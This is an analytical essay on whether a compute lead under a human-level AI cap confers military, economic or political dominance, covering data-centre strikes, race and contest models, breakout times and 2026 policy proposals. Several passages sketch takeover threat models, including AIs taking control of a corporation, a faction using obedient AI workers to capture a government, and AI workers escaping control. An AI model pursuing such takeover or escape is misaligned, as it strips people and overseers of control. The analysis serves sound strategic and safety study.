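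A state whose only advantage is a larger number of human-level workers seems unable to carry out a disarming strike. It might still achieve what *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure could give it this ability, and so could a new generation of drones. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be most at risk.

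That would be a great deal of power, but it falls short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that even superintelligence would give no decisive military advantage if deterrence survives. A LawAI commentary likewise holds that the winner of an AI race would not "rule the world" in that case.

### Superior power that didn't bring control

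From 1945 to 1949 the United States faced no threat of nuclear retaliation, yet it didn't dominate the world. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Whether a nuclear attack would have been decisive is open to dispute, but Winter-Levy also stresses that American leaders were reluctant to launch one. They thought the public wouldn't tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and they didn't want to start another war or be the aggressor.

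One case can't show that every leader would hold back. A less scrupulous government might attack, as might one that expected to lose its lead within a year. But in 1948 the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had none, whereas under a cap the follower has the same kind of AI worker as the leader, only fewer of them. In that respect, the American position was stronger than any that a compute lead would provide.

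Economic size has also been an unreliable guide to who wins wars. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far more powerful than its opponents but, in his view, failed completely. That is too harsh on the invasion of Iraq, which did remove the government. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted every attempt at contact. This is a weak example because nobody has much reason to conquer the island.

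In most of these cases the weaker side cared more about the outcome, and the stronger side wasn't willing to kill without limit. A stronger side with fewer scruples might get further. Economic size has counted for more in long wars between industrial states. In the Second World War, the Allies' greater production helped them wear down Germany and Japan. A war between nuclear powers might end before greater production could have that effect, or might stay limited because both sides feared escalation.

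### Data centres as targets

An enemy can also attack the compute itself. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, attribute the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone, although an Iranian news agency called it a deliberate attack. These were probably the first air strikes aimed at data centres, according to Kahn, and they disrupted banks, payments and delivery apps across the region.

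The attacks continued, and by August Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports. In September Amazon concluded that it couldn't restore the data and resources held only at two of its damaged sites. But most customers had been able to move to other regions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

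Ukraine did more damage in October. Its drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex within four days, then one owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and another serving the social network VKontakte. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but not three. ABC News reports that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. Destroying some of the cooling equipment outside can shut down a whole site, even if the servers aren't hit.

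The sites Ukraine hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services were back within about a month, though full repairs could take up to six months. The effect on Russian AI is less clear. All three of Yandex's supercomputers were in data centres that were hit, but as of mid-October neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether any supercomputers were damaged, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. If any were, sanctions would make their American chips hard to replace.

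Guns and nets around a data center can't stop massed drone attacks, and Russia can't afford layered air defence anywhere except Moscow, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia's biggest data centers* (2026). Spreading the compute out works better. Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, which left it less exposed than Russia. The United Arab Emirates is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) reports that smaller, hardened sites will replace the single campus.

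Attacks like these don't necessarily help the side with less compute. If a leader with eight times its rival's compute lost 11% of it, it would still have 7.1 times as much. The follower would have to destroy seven-eighths of the leader's compute to draw level, and the leader would be attacking the follower's compute too. If the leader has 8 units and the follower has 1, and each destroys half a unit of the other's, the ratio rises to 15 to 1. The follower gains only if it can destroy a much larger share of the leader's compute than it loses of its own, perhaps because the leader has concentrated its chips on a few large campuses.

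The targets in both wars were within range of fairly cheap drones, but most American data centres are an ocean away from China, which would need long-range missiles, saboteurs or hackers to hit them. A missile attack on American soil could lead to nuclear war, so deterrence protects the leader's data centres as well as the follower's independence. American chips in the Gulf have much less protection.

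A follower may also need few chips to fight. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces use AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on small Nvidia computers with roughly a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200. A million drones with one such computer each would carry the equivalent of about 71,000 H200s, or 29,000 B300s, which is about 1.4% of the compute available to Chinese users. There is also a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to spot radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

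Gupta and Reddie conclude that limits on compute do little to stop an adversary from acquiring such weapons. A compute lead would still help a state design better drones, train their models and find ways to stop enemy drones. But the number of drones either side can field depends mainly on how many motors, batteries and airframes its factories can make, and China makes all three in large numbers.

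## Judging a firm rather than a state

A company with most of the world's chips would have no army, so it couldn't use its lead in the ways a state could, but it might still try to outgrow everyone else. Tom Davidson considers this in an appendix to Forethought's analysis of whether one country could outgrow the world. He thinks a company is less likely than a country to succeed, but finds the idea "strikingly plausible".

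In the first step of his argument, the company gains a monopoly on the best AI. It might be the first to automate AI research and pull ahead by rapidly improving its algorithms. It could then protect its lead by buying most of the world's AI compute, which would be easier if its demonstrations attracted more investment or its software earned more from each chip. It could also lobby for rules that held back its rivals, or sabotage them. It would also fight antitrust cases and try to make the government depend on its services. If all this worked, the company would control nearly all the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

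In the second step, the company has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival catches up. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, which is too much to buy, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson generously assumes that it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine more months of monopoly. If the capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion, which is enough. But he expects capital to double only about once a year at first. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

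A reader pointed out that growth could start more slowly, with capital doubling in 2.4 months, and still reach the same result if it kept accelerating. Davidson also decided that he had started counting too early, because rivals catch up only after the burst of software progress ends, and by then the company would have abler AI and more experience with robots. In his revised scenario, the company starts with a six-month lead and about $250 billion of capital, which doubles every month at first and then faster. He finds this more plausible than his first version but would still bet against it.

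A human-level cap undermines the first step. Davidson describes a monopoly based on having better AI, but under a cap the company's rivals can reach the same limit, so its share of the world's AI workers would be roughly its share of the chips. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so the rest of the world would have three times as many AI workers as Google. The cap does remove the nine-month deadline, because a company keeps its chips when a rival's software catches up. But growth would also be slower without superhuman engineers, and governments would have years to notice what was happening.

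Companies do have one advantage over countries, which is that a single management can refuse sales that would help others catch up.

### What a company needs from others

A state controls its own territory, courts and armed forces. A company needs a state's permission to build data centres and connect them to the grid. It relies on courts to enforce its ownership of its chips, and it can't lawfully fight anyone who comes to take them. Moving abroad would put it under a different government, perhaps one less able to protect it.

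The leading company also needs suppliers. In the discussion of Forethought's analysis, Davidson argued that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could demand a large share of the profits from any collaboration. If the leader refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, lure away its staff and suppliers, or hack it. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because companies like ASML keep their most valuable secrets offline or in people's heads, and he expected any attempt to build the machines without ASML to take many months. Kokotajlo was assuming that the leader has superintelligent AI. A company with AI capped at human level could still make a very good offer for ASML, but the Dutch government could block the sale.

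Factories abroad bring similar problems. If an American company's AI workers design robots that a German factory builds, Germany can tax what the factory produces.

Rented compute is an even weaker basis for a lead. Suppose one company owns 1 million chips and rents 3 million more, while its rival owns 1 million. The first company leads by 4 to 1. If its cloud provider ends the contract, the two are level, and if the provider then rents the 3 million chips to the rival, the rival leads by 4 to 1. Even without ending the contract, the provider can raise the rent at renewal until it collects most of what the chips earn. The company would still have its AI workers, but little profit to spend on chips of its own.

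### Who gets the money from AI workers

Whether a company can keep reinvesting depends on what it can charge. If several firms sell equally good AI workers, they can undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of the chips and electricity. A cap makes this more likely because no firm can offer a smarter worker.

Suppose an hour of AI work costs $1 to supply. The most valuable hour is worth $21 to a customer, and each additional billion hours supplied per year lowers the value of the next hour by $1. Three situations give very different results.

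| Situation | Price per hour | Hours sold a year | Yearly gain to customers | Yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many sellers, plenty of chips | $1 | 20 billion | $200 billion | None |
| One seller, plenty of chips | $11 | 10 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Many sellers, chips for only 10 billion hours | $11 | 10 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion, shared |

When there are many sellers and plenty of chips, customers get the whole benefit. The leading firm can replace chips as they wear out, but it has no extra profit to extend its lead. A single seller makes the most profit by supplying half as many hours as competing sellers would, at 11 times the price.

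When chips are scarce, customers bid against each other for the available hours, so the price is just as high with many sellers as with one. A firm with a quarter of the chips would make $25 billion a year. Bringing prices down to cost takes enough chips as well as competition, and high profits encourage everyone to buy more chips.

The single seller would instead be limited by demand. Suppose it costs $3 to add the capacity for one more hour of work a year. The company's $100 billion would then pay for another 33 billion hours a year, more than three times what it already sells. But selling even 10 billion of them would push the price down to $1 and wipe out its profit. It would have to use the new workers itself, for example to design robots, or wait for demand to grow. Reinvestment could therefore turn a seller of AI labour into a conglomerate, which is close to what Davidson's second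 step requires. However, $100 billion is only a four-thousandth of the world's productive capital.

Davidson expects competition between AI companies to leave much of the gain with customers such as German manufacturers. A reader doubted this, because there would be few AI companies and superintelligent systems would be good at coordinating to keep prices high. The reader compared AI companies to the European traders who set out around 1500, who competed with one another without most of the gains going to the peoples who supplied the labour and raw materials. But the Europeans often used force, which weakens the comparison. Collusion is a more serious worry, and it doesn't require superintelligence, since human managers have fixed prices for centuries. However, a cartel would be hard to maintain if anyone with chips could run a free Chinese model of about the same ability.

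### From a firm's lead to a faction's

Paul Christiano, who thought a major country could use a technological lead to win a war, was much more sceptical about companies. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, he argued that a project with more compute than everyone else combined would account for a large share of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company. A project might instead have more compute than any single rival but only a small part of the total. If size mattered enough to make such a project dominant, its rivals would have a strong reason to pool their resources, and Christiano asked what would stop them.

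Kokotajlo answered that the second to tenth most powerful countries could also combine against the first but rarely do. He expected two or three alliances of similar strength instead. But he doubted that a company could take over the world just by selling good products, because it would attract attention and somebody would nationalise, tax or copy it. He also thought a government could more easily pay for a secret project, since it could tax the whole economy while a company has to satisfy investors.

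If AI is capped at human level, Christiano's side of this argument is stronger. Pooling chips doesn't create more AI workers, so being the largest company brings little extra benefit without an outright majority.

But a company may not have to defeat a state. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says he imagined a corporation taking over the American government through lobbying and activism, not by fighting it. Technology and perhaps some "skullduggery" would help. He usually assumed that AIs had already taken control of the corporation. He says small groups commonly gain control of large ones.

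He later suggested how this might begin. A company could persuade the government that the country must pool its compute to beat China. The details of the plan would put the company's managers in charge, or give most of the chips to its AI systems. A firm with a third of American compute would triple its workforce this way without buying any chips. This would be especially valuable under a cap, because its rivals' chips would be the main thing the firm lacked.

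A group that wanted to seize the whole state would also need people to run it, usually large numbers of officials and soldiers, who may refuse orders or warn others. Davidson worries that obedient AI systems could take their place. These systems wouldn't have to be smarter than the people they replaced, so capping AI at human level gives little protection. In the running example, a company with a third of American compute could run about 27 million AI workers, while the federal government has roughly two million civilian staff.

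Getting access would be harder. AI workers can't collect taxes or read police files until somebody gives them the accounts and the authority, and they can't replace soldiers without robots or drones. The danger is therefore greatest after a government has handed much of its work to AI from one supplier. Another reader of Davidson's analysis raised a longer-term problem. Governments can resist a wealthy elite largely because they have the population behind them, and a population that has become relatively poor may be much less able to help.

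A faction that captured the United States would gain American chips, wealth and nuclear weapons, but Russia and China could still retaliate against a nuclear attack. The faction's power at home might last a very long time, but its position abroad would be no stronger than the American government's had been.

### What governments can do now

American oversight of AI companies still depends heavily on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, it covers internal controls, audits and scrutiny by company boards, and the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to form safety teams and hire external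 auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitments set no deadline for finishing the audits. None of them concerns how many chips a company controls or how many AI workers it runs, so a company could pass every audit while gaining a majority of the world's compute.

The public can't easily judge the rest of the system. In August the White House said it had no plans to publish its framework for vetting the most advanced models before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

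Procurement gives the government more leverage. Anthropic's contracts barred the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

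The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that in August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not acted on a credible threat. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider in October, and Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

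Each side in that dispute had a reason to fear the other's control over AI workers. A company that can restrict or switch off a government's AI workforce has power over that government. But if the company must permit every lawful use, it can no longer refuse to help officials who want to misuse that workforce, at least until a court or legislature stops them.

Emergency powers go further, at least on paper. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic before choosing the supply-chain designation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the Act's reach depends on what the government demands. The legal publication Lawfare notes that its strongest powers were meant for steel mills and tank factories, which makes them an awkward fit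 for a dispute about an AI model's safety restrictions. They would probably fit a demand for computing capacity better, because telling a company to run AI workers for the army before serving other customers is much like telling a mill to fill the army's steel order first.

The president used the act in June to speed up weapons production, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). But the latest extension Lawfare mentions ran through September 2026, so a president could use the act now only if Congress has renewed it.

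The government could also try to become a part owner. It has taken stakes in other companies, but when senators asked a Pentagon official for the legal basis, he promised to send it but wouldn't say when, according to Lawfare.

Outright nationalisation would be easier under a cap than in an open race, where a government that seized an AI company might lose the researchers whose knowledge kept it ahead. Under a cap, the most valuable assets are the chips and a finished model, which the government would keep even if the staff left. It would still need engineers to run the data centres, but losing the researchers would do far less damage. A government would also gain more by seizing a company with a larger compute lead.

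## How a compute lead changes the incentive to race

Governments and companies want chips partly because they fear what a rival would do with them. How much they will risk to get ahead depends on what the winner gets. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assumed the most extreme case, in which the first team to build a powerful AI takes everything, and asked how much safety the competing teams would give up to finish first.

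### A race with one winner

In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a random level of capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. With probability *s* the winner's AI works as intended, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody.

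A team that loses to a successful rival gets a payoff of 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at

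s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. By letting the leader win, the runner-up gets *s* × (1 − *e*). The leader can add precautions until these two amounts are equal, at

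s = Δ / e

again up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has a 20% chance of avoiding disaster, and a leader that is 0.8 ahead has an 80% chance.

When µ is 2, the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. The paper's formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
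| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, information is also dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

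### What a cap changes

If AI is capped at human level, the first developer to reach that level can't go further, and the others eventually catch up. A developer that gets there eight months late loses eight months of income and influence, which is a lot of money but doesn't leave it permanently behind. Developers are therefore much less tempted to skip precautions to save a few weeks.

Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. But by May 2026 it was describing competition with China as an "ongoing contest for advantage", and warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

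The disaster in the model also becomes less likely to be total. Large numbers of human-level AI workers could still do great harm if they escaped control, but people would have other, equally capable AI workers to help stop them.

Under a cap, capability is also no longer a matter of luck, because a side's strength comes mostly from its chips and it can buy more of them. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't spend money to improve their position, so the model doesn't predict how much the two sides would spend on a compute lead. It still describes breakout well, because a side that abandons the cap is again racing for a prize that may go to whoever finishes first.

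### A contest for shares

Economists often use a simple formula for contests in which spending improves the odds. If two sides spend *c1* and *c2* on compute in pursuit of a prize worth *V*, side 1's chance of winning it, or its share of it, is

c1^r / (c1^r + c2^r)

Here *c* means spending, not capability. The exponent *r* sets how strongly spending affects the outcome. If one side spends twice as much as the other, its odds of winning are 4 to 1 when *r* is 2, but only 2 to 1 when *r* is 1.

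Each side keeps spending until another dollar brings in only a dollar's worth of the prize. When both spend the same amount, *c*, another dollar brings in *rV*/(4*c*), so equal rivals each stop at *rV*/4.

| *r* | Chance or share of a side that spends eight times as much | Spending by each of two equal rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 98.5% | V/2 |
| 1 | 89% | V/4 |
| 0.5 | 74% | V/8 |

In an open race, *r* may be high because a slightly better system could win nearly everything. Under a cap, *r* = 1 is a natural value, since a side's share of the world's AI workers is roughly its share of the compute. If a cap lowers *r* from 2 to 1, each rival's spending falls from *V*/2 to *V*/4. Together, the two sides then spend half of what the prize is worth, instead of spending its full value and gaining nothing by competing.

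The value of the prize, *V*, probably falls too, because a lead in human-level workers is less likely to be decisive. If *V* also halves, each side spends an eighth of the original prize. As long as physical work limits what AI workers can produce, *r* might be closer to 0.5. A cap could therefore greatly reduce spending on the race, though these numbers depend on values of *r* that nobody has measured.

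A cap can have the opposite effect on a weak follower, giving it more reason to stay in the race. Suppose export controls make each unit of compute eight times as expensive for the follower. With *r* at 1, each side spends about 9.9% of the prize and the follower gets 11.1% of it, a small profit. With *r* at 2, each side would spend 3% of the prize under the formula, but the follower would get only 1.5%, so it would do better to drop out. A state far behind in an open race might give up or look for another way to protect itself, but under a cap it always has a reason to buy more chips.

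A cap would also change what developers spend money on. In an open race, they spend heavily on researchers and ever larger training runs. Under a cap they would have no better model to train, so they would spend more on chips, power stations and factories, and on software that runs each AI worker on less compute. Much of this spending isn't wasted, because data centres earn money by doing useful work, and companies would build many of them even without rivals. The formula exaggerates the waste because it covers only the contest for the larger share.

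### When moving first still pays

When chips are scarce, a side that buys early also leaves fewer for its rival. Suppose two sides each expect to get 50 of the 100 chips on sale. If one finds 10 more elsewhere, it leads by 60 to 50, or 1.2 to 1. If it takes 10 that its rival would have bought, it leads by 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House and Pentagon official, as saying that a chip sale to China that Trump had approved would both triple the compute China added the next year and divert scarce chips from American firms.

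Long building times also reward an early start. According to ChinaTalk's *About that AI Middle East deal*, new power capacity is the main technological barrier to building data centres over the next five years. If one side starts building power stations two years before the other, and they let it run 10 million more AI workers, it gains 20 million worker-years before the other side's stations open. It keeps whatever those workers invented or built, and it can spend what they earned on more chips.

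Chips keep improving, which gives buyers a reason to wait. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, a buyer who waits two years gets almost twice as much for the same money. The early buyer has to earn enough in those two years to make up the difference. Moving first is therefore most valuable for things that stay useful for decades, such as grid connections, power stations and the skills needed to run a chip factory. It is least valuable for chips, unless someone else would buy them all.

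This gives both sides a reason to hurry, but a different reason from the one in the race to the precipice. A company rushing to open a data centre may overpay for turbines or upset its neighbours, but it has less reason to release an AI system it doesn't understand.

### Whether the cap would hold

The milder contest lasts only as long as both sides keep to the cap. Suppose breaking out of it, by building AI above human level, takes 24 unit-months of compute. A leader with 8 units could do this in 3 months, while a follower with 1 unit would need 24. If both started on the same day, the leader would have AI above human level 21 months before the follower did.

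The figure of 24 is made up, and real research doesn't speed up in exact proportion to compute. If testing took two months regardless of compute, the two sides would need 5 and 26 months, and the leader would still be 21 months ahead.

A cap gives the leader the option of breaking it to build superintelligence. This option is valuable even if the leader never uses it, and the follower has to worry about it constantly. In an interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo said that China and Russia might expect a country with self-improving superintelligence to undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders. Under the cap, the leader has no such system yet, but the follower knows the leader could build one within a few months.

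The follower could refuse the cap. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib expect China to reject any deal that keeps it in second place for good. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), they argue that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives a reason for optimism: China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. But a cap on ability alone would equalize only the quality of the two sides' AI workers. The leader would still be well ahead, with eight times as many workers and a much faster breakout.

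The leader could also cheat by hiding chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. But if both sides hid the same share, the leader would have more hidden compute. In the example, 1.5% of the leader's compute is 0.12 units, enough to break out in about 17 years, while the follower would need 133 years with the same share of its own. Better algorithms would shorten both times, perhaps enormously, but the leader would still have eight times as much hidden compute.

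### Compute that piles up under the cap

Every chip the two sides add while the cap holds makes breakout faster. If both sides' computing power grows tenfold, the leader has 80 units and the follower 10. The leader could then break out in about nine days and the follower in about ten weeks. The leader's head start would be shorter than before, but the follower would have only nine days to notice and respond, and nobody would have much time to make the new system safe.

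Tom Davidson calls this stored-up compute "dry tinder". In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he argues that its importance depends on how dangerous the world would have been without a cap. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid explosion and the risk of extinction was 10%, a cap that later failed could cause the explosion it was meant to prevent.

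Treaties do fail. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START nuclear agreements lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last of them in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The Iran nuclear agreement lasted barely two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, whose author helped write the AI Futures Project's plan, ranks the breakdown of a deal as a bigger danger than secret projects.

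One remedy is to let each side disable the other's chips. Forethought describes a plan in which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep running. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the compute that the other had added since signing it. In the example, that would reduce the two sides' compute from 80 and 10 units to 8 and 1, and lengthen the leader's breakout time from nine days to three months. That is a real improvement, but it also restores the original inequality.

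The leader may also dislike the bargain. If its economy has come to depend on eight times as many AI workers as the follower's, it has far more to lose when the chips stop running. The follower could use this to extract concessions in disputes that have nothing to do with AI.

Limiting chips would avoid the pile-up. *Additional research for Plan A*, which takes Davidson's criticism seriously, suggests holding back AI mainly by limiting compute instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. The two sides would still have to agree on the ratio of their compute. If both froze their stocks, the follower would stay at an eighth of the leader's compute. If only the leader froze and the follower added the equivalent of its current stock each year, they would be level after seven years. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to that.

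### Sabotage as a deterrent

A follower that can't match the leader or trust it might threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction with nuclear weapons. Under this arrangement, no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

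Whether the threat works depends on what the leader stands to gain and lose. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops the breakout, *G* the leader's gain if it succeeds, and *L* its loss if it doesn't. The leader holds back if

q × L > (1 − q) × G

If the leader would gain four times as much from winning a race as it would lose from being sabotaged, sabotage has to succeed more than 80% of the time to deter it. If the gain and loss are equal, anything above 50% is enough. A cap makes deterrence easier because the leader already earns a great deal from its AI workers and would risk that income by racing. It also gives both sides a clearer line to watch than in an open race, where it is hard to tell an ordinary new model from a bid for dominance.

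Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotaging a dangerous project would be relatively easy, but the breakout example suggests that the sabotage would have to be very thorough. Suppose the follower notices after one month and destroys half the leader's chips. The leader has 16 unit-months of work left and only 4 units, so it takes five months in total instead of three. Ukraine's strikes in October reached sites with about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. A loss of that size would delay the leader by about a week.

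Hackers might do better by corrupting the work itself, which could force the leader to start over. But the leader would still have its chips, so it could try again in another three months. The follower would have to keep succeeding against a leader that now knew what to look for.

The leader can switch chips from serving customers to a breakout within a day, and three months leave little time to gather evidence and decide how to respond. A nervous follower might therefore attack data centres while they are still under construction, before the leader has broken any rule. If the follower expects to lose its chance to act, the compute lead could itself become a reason for war, even though deterrence is supposed to make the cap stable. Giving inspectors access to the data centres would help both sides more than bigger threats would, because the follower would learn of a breakout sooner and the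 leader would face fewer false alarms.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against racing from the assumptions that supporters of a race make. Supporters assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. Mateusz summarises the three dangers that the report draws from these assumptions.

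In a race, both sides cut corners to finish first, so they may lose control of the AI they build. A state that expects to lose has a reason to attack while it still can. If the race produces an overwhelmingly powerful system, whoever controls it could dominate their own country as well as its rivals, which would destroy the democracy the race was meant to protect. All these dangers grow with the advantage from winning, so anyone who expects that advantage to be large should be especially reluctant to race.

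Mateusz doubts that China will race regardless of what the United States does, which is the usual argument against American restraint. If China would race anyway, restraint would give up the advantage without removing the danger. A US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but the journalist Garrison Lovely found that it cited no evidence that China was seeking this kind of advantage. As of early 2025, Mateusz thought the Chinese Communist Party was mostly interested in particular uses of AI and treated it as one priority among many. If so, an American crash programme might prompt China to start racing. Anthropic is more worried about China's aims and cites the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. But a country can spend that much to become a leading power in AI without planning to dominate the world.

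One could also reply that superintelligence might not be decisive. Mateusz accepts this but argues that it makes the race look no better. Both sides could end up in something like the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons and neither able to win. The leader might gain enough to bargain harder, or even to win a war with heavy losses, but that is far less than supporters of the race hoped for.

The argument is persuasive about the dangers, but it doesn't prove that a rational state would hold back. A leader that could break out before anyone reacted might take the risk, and a follower that expected this might want to move first. While a cap holds, it weakens the trap, because a lead in numbers gives the follower less reason to strike early, but the whole argument applies again at the moment of breakout.

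### How current proposals treat unequal compute

None of the main proposals of 2026 would require the United States to give up its compute lead at the start. They differ on whether to protect that lead, share what it produces or make it less frightening.

Dario Amodei wants to protect the compute lead. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among democracies on the pace of progress, and talks with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for American legislation, rejected a general pause, and repeated that the United States should maintain export controls while pursuing coordination with China.

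The most concrete limit in the November plan is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout.

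Chinese models were about eight months behind the American frontier in government tests in April. A two-month delay would use up a quarter of that gap, which supports Amodei's view that America is far enough ahead to afford reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and also supports the three chip-control bills that Amodei endorses. Lifland objects that getting risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead.

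In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the present gap between the United States and China. The 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be just long enough, but the United States can't use that lead to proceed more cautiously and still keep it unless China slows down too.

Anthropic also has a stake in the result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A rule that slows everyone down burdens the leader least, though that doesn't make Anthropic's arguments wrong.

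AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* comes much closer to a human-level cap. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as slowing research, making laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and inspect each other's data centres. They would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability and let people everywhere use the resulting systems. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and have AIs work on safety.

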